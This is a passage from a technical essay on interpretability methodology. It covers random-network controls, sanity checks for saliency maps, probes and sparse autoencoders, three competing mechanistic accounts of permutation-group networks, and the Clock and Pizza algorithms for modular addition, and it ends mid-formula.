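Several interpretability methods give similarly favourable results on trained networks and networks with random weights. Such a result is poor evidence of a learned mechanism, because it would probably have appeared without any training. Neuroscientists demonstrated a similar weakness in brain scanning in 2009, when they found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

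### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They divided the scan into 8,064 small blocks (voxels) and tested each one for a signal change while a photograph was on screen. A voxel counted as active if chance alone would produce a change that large less than once in a thousand tests. Sixteen voxels met this threshold, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

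At a threshold of one in a thousand, 8,064 tests should give about eight false positives. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or 99.97%. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold. In their journal paper of the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant studies in *NeuroImage* in 2008, of which 67 had made no correction.

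Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), argue that interpretability has dead salmon of its own. They use the term narrowly, for cases where a researcher runs a complete analysis on a system that certainly lacks the relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. Their review of earlier work finds such cases in five families of methods:

| Method | What it does | Result on random networks |
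|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Mark the parts of an input that most affected the output | Maps that still look plausible |
| Probing | Trains a classifier to read a property from activations | High accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoders | Rewrite activations using a learned dictionary of directions | Features that seem interpretable |
| Circuit discovery | Searches for a few components that reproduce the network's behaviour | Many incompatible circuits, in toy models |
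| Causal abstraction | Checks whether swapping activations between inputs changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts | Algorithms that appear to fit |

They also ran their own version of the dead salmon study. They fed 300 film-review sentences to a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, as it removed the apparent brain activity in the salmon. But this correction doesn't help when a method scores far above chance on both trained and random networks.

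### Saliency maps and probes

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several ways of making saliency maps for image classifiers. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. A map that depends on what the network has learned about the images should change in both tests.

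Plain gradient maps, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed the randomisation test. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back to the image, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

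Results from two other methods, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, show why looking at the maps is not enough. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. But when they accounted for whether each pixel counted for or against the classification, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that failing methods had given researchers "the answer we wanted to hear", because people also find edges meaningful.

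A method can fail the check and still be useful, because the result depends partly on the images. If most of an image's edges are on the relevant object, a correct map will look like an edge map. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply to Adebayo and colleagues, used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object, and its maps were visibly different from those it produced for a random network.

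A probe can also succeed without revealing much about the network if the probe itself learns the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. As a control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept it fixed, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. ELMo's training did not involve these invented tags, so the probe had to memorise them.

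A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which is 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the second. The first probe's high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe scored nearly as well on the random tags.

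Selectivity can also differ between trained and untrained networks when accuracy is almost the same. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, through an untrained network. A linear probe scored 96.3% on the result and 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the untrained network made it easy to identify each word and look up its usual tag, while the probe on the trained layer had to rely more on something ELMo had learned.

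This control assumes that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. If the model's representations help with the random tags, the control doesn't isolate the probe's contribution.

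Researchers still adapt the control to new shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies a model's internal states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, where a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this control.

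### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to SAEs. They used the Pythia family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the same model before any training;
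- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- a model like the previous one, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- a control that kept the trained weights but received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) The same word therefore looked different to the model every time.

The researchers trained the SAEs on 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation vectors had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model described the text that activated the feature, and the researchers scored how well the description distinguished that text from text that did not activate it.

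In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar. The gap in description scores narrowed as the models grew, which may be why Bricken and colleagues, working with one-layer transformers in 2023, found that such scores did separate trained networks from random ones.

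Heap and colleagues did find one measure that distinguished the trained models from the random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random models. For example, one feature from an untrained model responded to "trainers", whether the word meant shoes, sports coaches or medical simulators. A feature from a trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies. Single-token features are easy to describe accurately, so a set of features can get a high average score even if none of them represents anything more abstract.

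*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found another difference. SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 also earned high description scores, but different SAE training runs did not produce the same features. The paper therefore proposes using stability across runs as well as the scores.

A different control uses a trained language model but restricts what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze at random values either the SAE's dictionary directions or the weights that determine when each direction activates. In a third version, the directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with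 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a probing test, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of whether editing features changes one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

These near-ties are less damaging than they look. On the editing test, the versions with fully fixed parts scored about 0.57 to 0.63, and only the third version, whose directions can still move considerably, matched ordinary SAEs. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can turn until its cosine similarity to that feature is 0.6 and still satisfy the limit, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs themselves.

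### What a random-network control adds

Méloux and colleagues propose using a statistical test to compare trained and untrained networks. Suppose a probe predicts sentiment from a trained network's activations with 80% accuracy, and a researcher wants to know whether this is evidence that training contributed anything.

1. Severity depends on how the probe would have scored if training had contributed nothing. An untrained network is an example of exactly that.
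2. The researcher makes *B* networks with the same architecture and random weights, and repeats the whole analysis on each.
3. If *k* of them score at least 80%, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). This estimates how often a random network would do at least as well as the trained one.
4. With *B* = 100 and *k* = 3, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.04. The claim that training contributed passes with a severity of roughly 0.96. With *k* = 60, the severity is only about 0.40, although 80% is still far better than guessing.

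Even 20 random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, provided that none of them matches the trained network (1/21 ≈ 0.048).

In their own experiments, Méloux and colleagues compared each trained model with 100 randomised ones. Sentiment probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than chance, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. Treating the negative sentiment result as proof of no difference would repeat Ms. Rosy's mistake. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers.

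Getting better results on trained networks than on untrained ones shows that training matters, but not that the proposed mechanism is the right one. In the earlier example of ten seeds, suppose the detector for mechanism M fires on all ten trained networks and on none of 100 untrained ones. The detector may still be responding to another learned mechanism instead of M. Testing it on untrained networks cannot reveal this error, because they have learned neither mechanism.

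Méloux and colleagues give a small example of two explanations that fit equally well. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher ablates B by setting it to 0, A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and B does the same if A is ablated. Each looks like the complete circuit, and comparing them with random networks would not help to choose between them. Setting A to 0 while leaving B alone shows that A is not the whole circuit. If it were, the output would always be 0, but B keeps the output equal to the input.

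To test whether a method finds the right features, researchers need a system whose features they already know. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions, about 20 at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%.

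Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) did something similar in *Sparse Transformer* with a real language model. They built a small model whose architecture forces its neurons to specialise, and used these neurons as the reference. Transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input, recovered the neurons' vectors with 52.6% higher cosine similarity than SAEs did. Comparing a method's results with this reference can expose a method that finds the wrong units, but a method that succeeds on such an unusual model may not succeed on ordinary ones.

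### Structure that random networks inherit

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still contain information about its input. Heap and colleagues show how this could explain their results. Suppose each word's embedding is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists a few active features and *D* gives each feature a direction. A random layer that multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* produces *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but leaves the same few features active, and an SAE may be able to find them. In small experiments, random networks with non-linear layers also seemed to preserve this structure or strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or strengthening it matters more in large models.

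Adebayo and colleagues point to earlier work in which randomly initialised networks, fitted to a single image, could remove noise from it or fill in missing parts. An explanation that does not depend on the learned weights may therefore still be informative about the architecture.

A method can score well on a random network without being wrong. When an SAE finds a feature for "trainers" in an untrained model, the activations do distinguish that word from others, and the mistake is to credit the feature to training. Researchers can separate what the embeddings contain from what the later layers learned by keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers above them. Méloux and colleagues did this with a Pythia model, using probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. With random layers,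 this fell to about 38% by the last layer, while probes on the final trained layers did clearly better than those on the random ones. This suggests that much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings and that the layers above them learned something as well.

This defence of the methods makes universality harder to establish. Two language models could both have a feature for "trainers" simply because both receive the word as input, so finding the feature in both would be weak evidence that they had learned the same thing. Researchers who match features between trained networks therefore need to know how many would match between random ones. That number serves as a null baseline, like the score a similarity measure gives when there is no real similarity to detect.

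## Three explanations of the same group-multiplication networks

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that training mattered, but not which mechanism it produced. That mechanism is hard to identify. Three teams of researchers examined the same design of small network, trained on the same task of combining permutations, and gave three different accounts of how it works. Chughtai and colleagues gave the first, and their conclusion about universality depends on it.

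### Combining permutations

A permutation of five items is a rule for rearranging them. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such rules, and applying one and then another always has the same effect as some single rule. For example, swapping the first two items of 1 2 3 4 5 and then reversing the list gives 5 4 3 1 2. Reversing first and then swapping gives 4 5 3 2 1, so the order matters. The 120 permutations, with this way of combining them, form the group S5.

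The network is trained to predict the composition of two permutations. Its one hidden layer has 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second, and replaces negative sums with zero. The output layer turns their activations into a score for each of the 120 possible answers. The network trains on only some of the 14,400 possible input pairs. It memorises these first and, much later in training, suddenly starts getting the others right.

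### The matrix account

A representation assigns a square matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The simplest useful one for S5 is the sign representation, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. Two odd permutations combine into an even one, which matches −1 × −1 = 1.

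Another representation uses 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle the five coordinates of a vector. They all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Setting that direction aside leaves a four-dimensional representation, called the standard representation, which is irreducible, meaning it cannot be broken down any further. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

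Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks find the answer by multiplying such matrices. If the inputs are *a* and *b*, and ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The input weights convert *a* and *b* into ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. The hidden layer multiplies these to get ρ(*ab*), the matrix of the correct answer.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output layer multiplies ρ(*ab*) by the matrix of the permutation that undoes *c*, and adds up the diagonal of the result.

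The sum of the diagonal is called the character. It is largest when *c* is correct, because undoing *c* then leaves every item where it started. In the standard representation, the character is the number of items left in place, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4, an answer off by one swap scores 2, and one that puts every item in the wrong place scores −1.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this account on one network in four ways. First, they found that its output scores had a correlation of 0.767 with the character of the standard representation, 0.509 with that of the sign representation, and zero with the others. Because these two characters are uncorrelated, their squared correlations can be added, which shows that together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Using only this part of the scores reduced the network's loss (its measure of error) by 70%.

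Next, they looked at the input and output weights. These could have varied in 120 independent directions but used only 17, 16 for the entries of the standard representation's 4 × 4 matrices and one for the sign. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 worked with the standard representation, 7 worked with the sign, and 2 never fired. The researchers could also recover the matrices ρ(*ab*) from the activations almost exactly. Finally, they ablated the part of the activations corresponding to ρ(*ab*) in the standard representation. The loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 a network would get by treating all answers as equally likely. Ablating parts that the algorithm does not use did not raise the loss.

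The multiplication in step 2 had the weakest support, because only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons corresponded to the product ρ(*ab*). Most of the rest corresponded to ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) separately, and 12.1% to none of the three.

To study universality, Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each. In every case, the representations a network had learned explained at least 93% of the variance in its input and output weights, which they took as evidence for weak universality. But when they trained 50 networks on S5 with different seeds, the networks did not all learn the same representations, which the researchers took as evidence against strong universality. Most learned two, usually the sign and the standard, but some learned different ones or more than two.

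They had also expected networks to prefer lower-dimensional representations, but this was only loosely true. Networks often learned five-dimensional representations, and they learned the standard four-dimensional representation more often than the other four-dimensional one. The matrix account did not explain why.

### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of permutations of six items. They concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign.

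Their account uses subgroups and cosets. The 24 permutations that leave item 1 in first place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another. The remaining 96 permutations fall into four more sets of 24, according to where they send item 1. These five sets are the cosets of the subgroup. Sorting permutations by which item they bring to a given place gives another family of cosets.

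Stander and colleagues noticed that the inputs to one neuron clustered around a few values, one for each coset of a subgroup with 20 members. S5 has 156 subgroups, so they could check each neuron against all of them. For more than 99.2% of neurons, knowing the coset explained some of the variation in the input, and for the vast majority of these neurons, it explained almost all the variation.

One type of neuron detects whether the combined permutation sends item 1 to fifth place. It assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It takes the number for the place where the first permutation puts item 1, and subtracts the number for the place whose item the second permutation moves to fifth. Suppose the first permutation sends item 1 to second place. If the second permutation moves the item in second place to fifth, the neuron computes 2 − 2 = 0. If the second permutation moves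 the item in fourth place to fifth instead, the neuron computes 2 − (−2) = 4.

The sum is zero exactly when item 1 ends up in fifth place. A neuron with all the signs reversed fires when the sum is negative. When either neuron fires, the output layer gives higher scores to answers that do not send item 1 to fifth place. A network that checks all 25 combinations of item and place can identify the permutation without multiplying any matrices.

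Stander and colleagues then removed every neuron whose input was not concentrated on cosets. Accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and in the other two it fell to 99% and 98%. With a much stricter threshold, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons and still had 100% accuracy.

### Evidence that fits both accounts

We would expect these output scores from either algorithm. A candidate answer shares one coset with the correct answer for each item it sends to the right place. The character of the standard representation is the number of such items minus 1, so a network that counts shared cosets and a network that multiplies matrices would produce perfectly correlated scores. The 84.8% is good evidence that the scores are not arbitrary, but it has no severity as a test of which algorithm produced them.

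Recovering ρ(*ab*) from the activations is also weaker evidence of matrix multiplication than it seems. The output layer computes weighted sums of the activations. If those sums follow the character for all 120 candidates, one can compute every entry of ρ(*ab*) from them, however the network produced the activations. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that the hidden layer contained this information, but not that the layer obtained it by multiplying two matrices.

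The ablations also fail to distinguish the representation explanation from the coset explanation. Chughtai and colleagues kept the parts of the network associated with representations, and Stander and colleagues kept the neurons concentrated on cosets. The network still worked in both cases, as we would expect if the same neurons have both properties.

Stander and colleagues did find evidence the matrix account had not predicted, such as the concentration on cosets. They also found that neurons detecting the same coset had similar effects on the output scores, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were the same apart from a relabelling of the items. Stander and colleagues also looked for the stored matrices and the multiplication step, and found neither except for the sign representation.

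But the coset account was incomplete too. Each neuron also used only one irreducible representation. Being constant on cosets does not guarantee this, and Stander and colleagues said that they could not explain it.

### Interventions on networks without cosets

Because several theories can fit the same observations, Stander and colleagues also intervened on the networks. They swapped the two sets of input weights, reversed the signs of one or both sets, replaced the neurons' activation function with the absolute value, and added random noise with a mean of 1 or −1. The coset account correctly predicted the direction of each effect. For example, it predicted that reversing the signs of both sets would do no harm, because a sum of zero stays zero, but that reversing only one would ruin the cancellation.

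In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then ran the same interventions on 128 networks that add numbers modulo 53 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53). Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero. It has no cosets that a coset circuit could use, so the coset account is certainly false for these networks.

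| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two sets of input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the right sign only | 0% | 0% |
| Use the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

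Every effect went in the same direction. The coset account's predictions came true even though the account was false for these networks. The interventions were therefore not a severe test in Mayo's sense, and passing them provides very little evidence about whether a network uses cosets. This control can expose an error that a control with an untrained network cannot, because these networks had learned to solve their task by a different method.

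Replacing the neurons' activation function with the absolute value lowered the loss in the S5 networks. Stander and colleagues considered this a strange property that the matrix account did not predict. Wu and colleagues give a more general explanation. A neuron that replaces negative sums with zero computes (*x* + |*x*|)/2, where *x* is the sum of its inputs. In the circuit they describe, the *x*/2 parts cancel across neurons, leaving |*x*|/2, so using |*x*| has about the same effect as doubling the activations. This makes an accurate network more confident and lowers its loss.

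The effects differed in size. Noise with an average of 1 cut accuracy to 88% on S5 and to about 50% on addition, although Wu and colleagues also trained their networks for fewer steps, which could account for some of the difference. Stander and colleagues predicted only the direction of each effect. A coset account that also predicted how much accuracy would fall might have faced a harder test. A failed prediction of direction would still have counted heavily against their explanation, and Wu and colleagues accordingly describe such interventions as better at refuting an explanation than at confirming one.

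### The ρ-set account

Wu and colleagues proposed a third account that includes what the first two got right. In four dimensions, five points can all be the same distance from one another, as the four corners of a regular tetrahedron are in three. The matrices of the standard representation rotate and reflect the four-dimensional space so that these five points only trade places. Wu and colleagues call a set of points that a representation ρ rearranges in this way a ρ-set.

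Measuring the five points along any one direction gives five numbers that add up to zero, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example. The coset account allows any five numbers. A neuron using 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 would also be constant on cosets, but its numbers add up to 5, so it would mix the standard representation with a constant. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have the ρ-set form exactly when they use a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Chughtai and colleagues had found the first property, and Stander and colleagues the second.

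The new account also describes how the neurons work together. All the neurons for a given representation measure its points along the same direction, and every pair of points has at least one neuron. For the standard representation, this makes 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. Let *v*₁ to *v*₅ be the five numbers, and let *g* be the rearrangement that remains when one compares a candidate answer with the correct one (formally, *a*⁻¹*cb*⁻¹). Apart from a constant and an overall scale, the candidate's score is

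score = −[max(0, *v*₁ − *v*_*g*(1)) + … + max(0, *v*₅ − *v*_*g*(5))].

If the candidate is correct, *g* leaves every point in place and the score is 0. If *g* swaps the points with values 4 and 2, the score is −2, and if it swaps those with values 4 and −4, the score is −8. If the five values all differ, every wrong candidate scores below zero.

This account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. The smallest ρ-set has 5 points for the standard representation and 10 for the other four-dimensional one, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. The fewer points a representation's smallest ρ-set has, the more often Chughtai and colleagues' networks had learned it. The six-dimensional representation needs the most points, 20, and none of the 50 networks had learned it.

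Those frequencies were already known, but the ρ-set account was not designed to explain them, so under Zahar's amendment they count as novel support. The support is imperfect because some networks learned one of the five-dimensional representations even though a complete circuit for it would need 144 neurons, more than the hidden layer has.

### Explanations as proofs

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs about the networks' accuracy, a method they took from Gross and colleagues. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee how well it performs without trying every input.

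A program called a verifier receives the network's weights and a proposed explanation of them. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the correct answer's lead, which is how far its score is above the highest wrong score. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Suppose the lead is 2 in the idealised network. If the differences could reduce it by at most 1.5, the real network must also get the answer right. If they could reduce it by 2.5, the verifier cannot guarantee that answer, even though the network may still get it right. The proportion of inputs with a guarantee is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

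The explanation saves work because, in an idealised ρ-set network, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer. The winning margin is then the same for all 14,400 inputs, so the verifier runs the idealised network only once. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input on the real network. Researchers call a proof compact if it is shorter than an exhaustive check.

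The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, which lowers the bound. Wu and colleagues ran the least reliable step of their procedure several times on each network and kept the explanation with the highest bound. This selection cannot raise a bound above the network's true accuracy, which removes one of the usual dangers of searching for a good result.

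Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, using the same training examples but different random starting weights. Their average accuracy, measured on every input, was 100%. The ρ-set verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but its average bound was 50.4% because it could guarantee nothing for about half of them. The coset verifier gave a bound of 0% for every network. It did no better on networks trained without an output bias, a term the coset account had left out.

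Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found two common departures from their account. In some networks, the neurons did not all measure along the same direction. In others, some of the pairs of points had no neuron. The 55 networks with neither fault had an average bound of 91.7%. They contributed 50.4 percentage points to the overall average, and the other 45 contributed almost nothing. This suggests that the verifier rarely gives a good bound to a network that works in some other way. But Wu and colleagues discovered the two faults by investigating low bounds, so the 91.7% is not an independent test of the account.

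A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, because the idealised network has to stay close to the real one, but a bound of zero is much weaker evidence against it. Wu and colleagues warn that translating an informal explanation into a verifier requires judgement, and that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset verifier may have been stricter than necessary. The neurons are concentrated on cosets, even though the verifier could not guarantee any accuracy from this fact alone. The method's success also depends on what is being bounded, since Wu and colleagues got no meaningful guarantee when they adapted their verifier to bound the loss instead of the accuracy.

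### What training provably produces

More recently, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived some of these patterns from the training process. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, they prove that, from almost any random starting point, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. Some groups have representations that come in mirror-image pairs, and a neuron that learns one of these keeps both members of the pair. The proof also shows that, within the representation, the neuron's weights become rank-one matrices, which means that two vectors are enough to specify each matrix, and that the input and output matrices align with one another. Wu and colleagues had observed this structure in their S5 networks.

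The theorem applies to a simplified network whose neurons square their inputs instead of replacing negative ones with zero, and which is trained on every pair of inputs. The proof uses an approximation that is accurate while the output scores are small. The theorem describes individual neurons, so it does not establish that they share a direction or cover every pair of points. He et al. prove that the neurons jointly produce correct answers for groups in which order does not matter, but rely on experiments for groups like S5.

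In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study networks that combine a sequence of *k* group elements. They prove that networks starting from very small weights learn one representation at a time. With the simplest input encoding, the priority of a representation of dimension *n* is proportional to 1/*n*^((*k*−1)/2) if its matrices can be written with real numbers, as they can for S5. A four-dimensional representation therefore has 1.2 times the priority of a six-dimensional one when *k* = 2, and 2.25 times when *k* = 5. Marchetti and colleagues call this a form of strong universality, and suggest that Chughtai and colleagues had trouble detecting it because the effect is small with only two inputs.

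This is a claim about the order of learning and does not contradict the finding that trained networks end up with different representations. The networks in this theory must reproduce the exact encoding of the answer, so they reach zero error only after learning every representation in that encoding. Chughtai and colleagues' networks only had to give the correct answer the highest score, and two representations could be enough for that.

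He and colleagues found a different pattern in networks trained on permutations of four items, where higher-dimensional representations took up a larger share of the neurons. They attribute this to the random starting weights, which contain more of those representations. The two results concern different quantities under different training conditions, so a universality claim about which representations networks tend to use needs to specify the quantity and the conditions.

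### Which universality claim survives

Strong universality fails under all three explanations, so the evidence against it does not depend on which one is right. The networks differ in which representations they learn, which subgroups their neurons use, and whether they have a complete ρ-set circuit.

Weak universality is harder to judge, because the claim that networks use representations rules out nothing by itself. Any list of 120 numbers, one for each permutation, is a combination of parts from the seven irreducible representations. The narrower claim that each neuron uses only one representation is falsifiable. On average, a random list of weights would have 13% (16/120) of its variance in the standard representation and 30% in the six-dimensional one. Wu and colleagues required 95% of a neuron's variance to be in one representation before they assigned the neuron to it.

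They report that all 100 of their networks had neurons that used a single representation and were concentrated on cosets. If 5% of seeds produced exceptions, the chance of seeing none in 100 networks would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The claim that more than 95% of seeds give networks with both properties therefore passes with a severity of 0.994, if the method of identifying the properties is reliable. This claim covers only S5 networks with this architecture and training set. Wu and colleagues also found some of the same regularities within individual neurons for every other finite group they examined, which gives some support for a similar claim beyond S5.

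The evidence that the networks share an algorithm is much weaker. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks implemented the matrix algorithm, but their evidence did not establish the multiplication step. The ρ-set account explains how the neurons produce the answer, but only 55 of the 100 networks fit it. If we take that count at face value, the claim that more than half of seeds produce a ρ-set network has a severity of 0.82, and the claim that more than 80% do has a severity of practically zero. The account fit 52% of networks for permutations of four items and only 22% for A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five items.

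A defender could restrict the claim to well-trained networks. The S5 networks whose neurons measured along different directions tended to have higher losses and larger weights, and Wu and colleagues suggest that these networks had reached a poor solution. The restriction would be a progressive change if it correctly predicted, from losses and weights alone, which new networks would fit the account. The networks with missing pairs are harder to explain this way. For A5, Wu and colleagues doubled the number of hidden neurons and reduced the penalty on large weights, partly to make missing pairs less common, but neither change had a significant effect.

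## The Clock and Pizza counterexample in modular addition

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1, because 10 + 3 = 13, and dividing 13 by 12 leaves 1. Numbers added this way form a group, like the permutations in the previous section, but a simpler one in which order does not matter. In 2023, two teams described different algorithms that small networks use for modular addition, and other researchers took the difference as evidence against universality. Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference is only apparent.

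### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.) They concluded that the network places numbers around a dial and adds their angles, a method that later became known as the Clock algorithm. On an ordinary 12-hour dial, it would compute 10 + 3 like this:

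1. The embedding turns each number into a point on a circle, whose coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle from 12 o'clock. The number 10 is at 300°, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, or (0, 1).
2. The network multiplies these coordinates to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. The cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 30°, which is 1 o'clock.
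3. The output layer gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, here 30°. Candidate 1 scores 1, candidate 2 scores 0.87, and candidate 7, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the dial, the runner-up would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer. The network therefore used five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. One circle has a frequency of 52, meaning that adding 1 moves a point 52 places around it, so the neighbour of the right answer lands almost opposite it and scores −0.97. The output layer adds up the scores from all five circles, and only the right answer has a high total.

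Scores of this form at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's output. Removing all the other frequencies from the output reduced the loss by 70%. The output layer reads ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from treating all answers as equally likely.

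### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. A transformer can do this with attention because attention combines information from different input positions using weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention weights of some at a constant value. These networks could not use attention to multiply, but they still learned the task.

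Zhong and colleagues found that the networks used the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour dial, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), in the direction of 15°, half the angle of 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 11 and 2, which also add up to 1, is (0.68, 0.18), in the same direction but farther out. The midpoint of 5 and 8, another such pair, is (−0.68, −0.18), on the other side of the centre. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on this line, and every other answer has its own line, so the dial divides into slices like a pizza. The network has to determine which slice the midpoint is in. To treat opposite slices alike, it needs absolute values, which a pair of neurons can compute, with one firing for positive sums and the other for negative ones.

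The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, and every score is multiplied by it:

- **Clock:** score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
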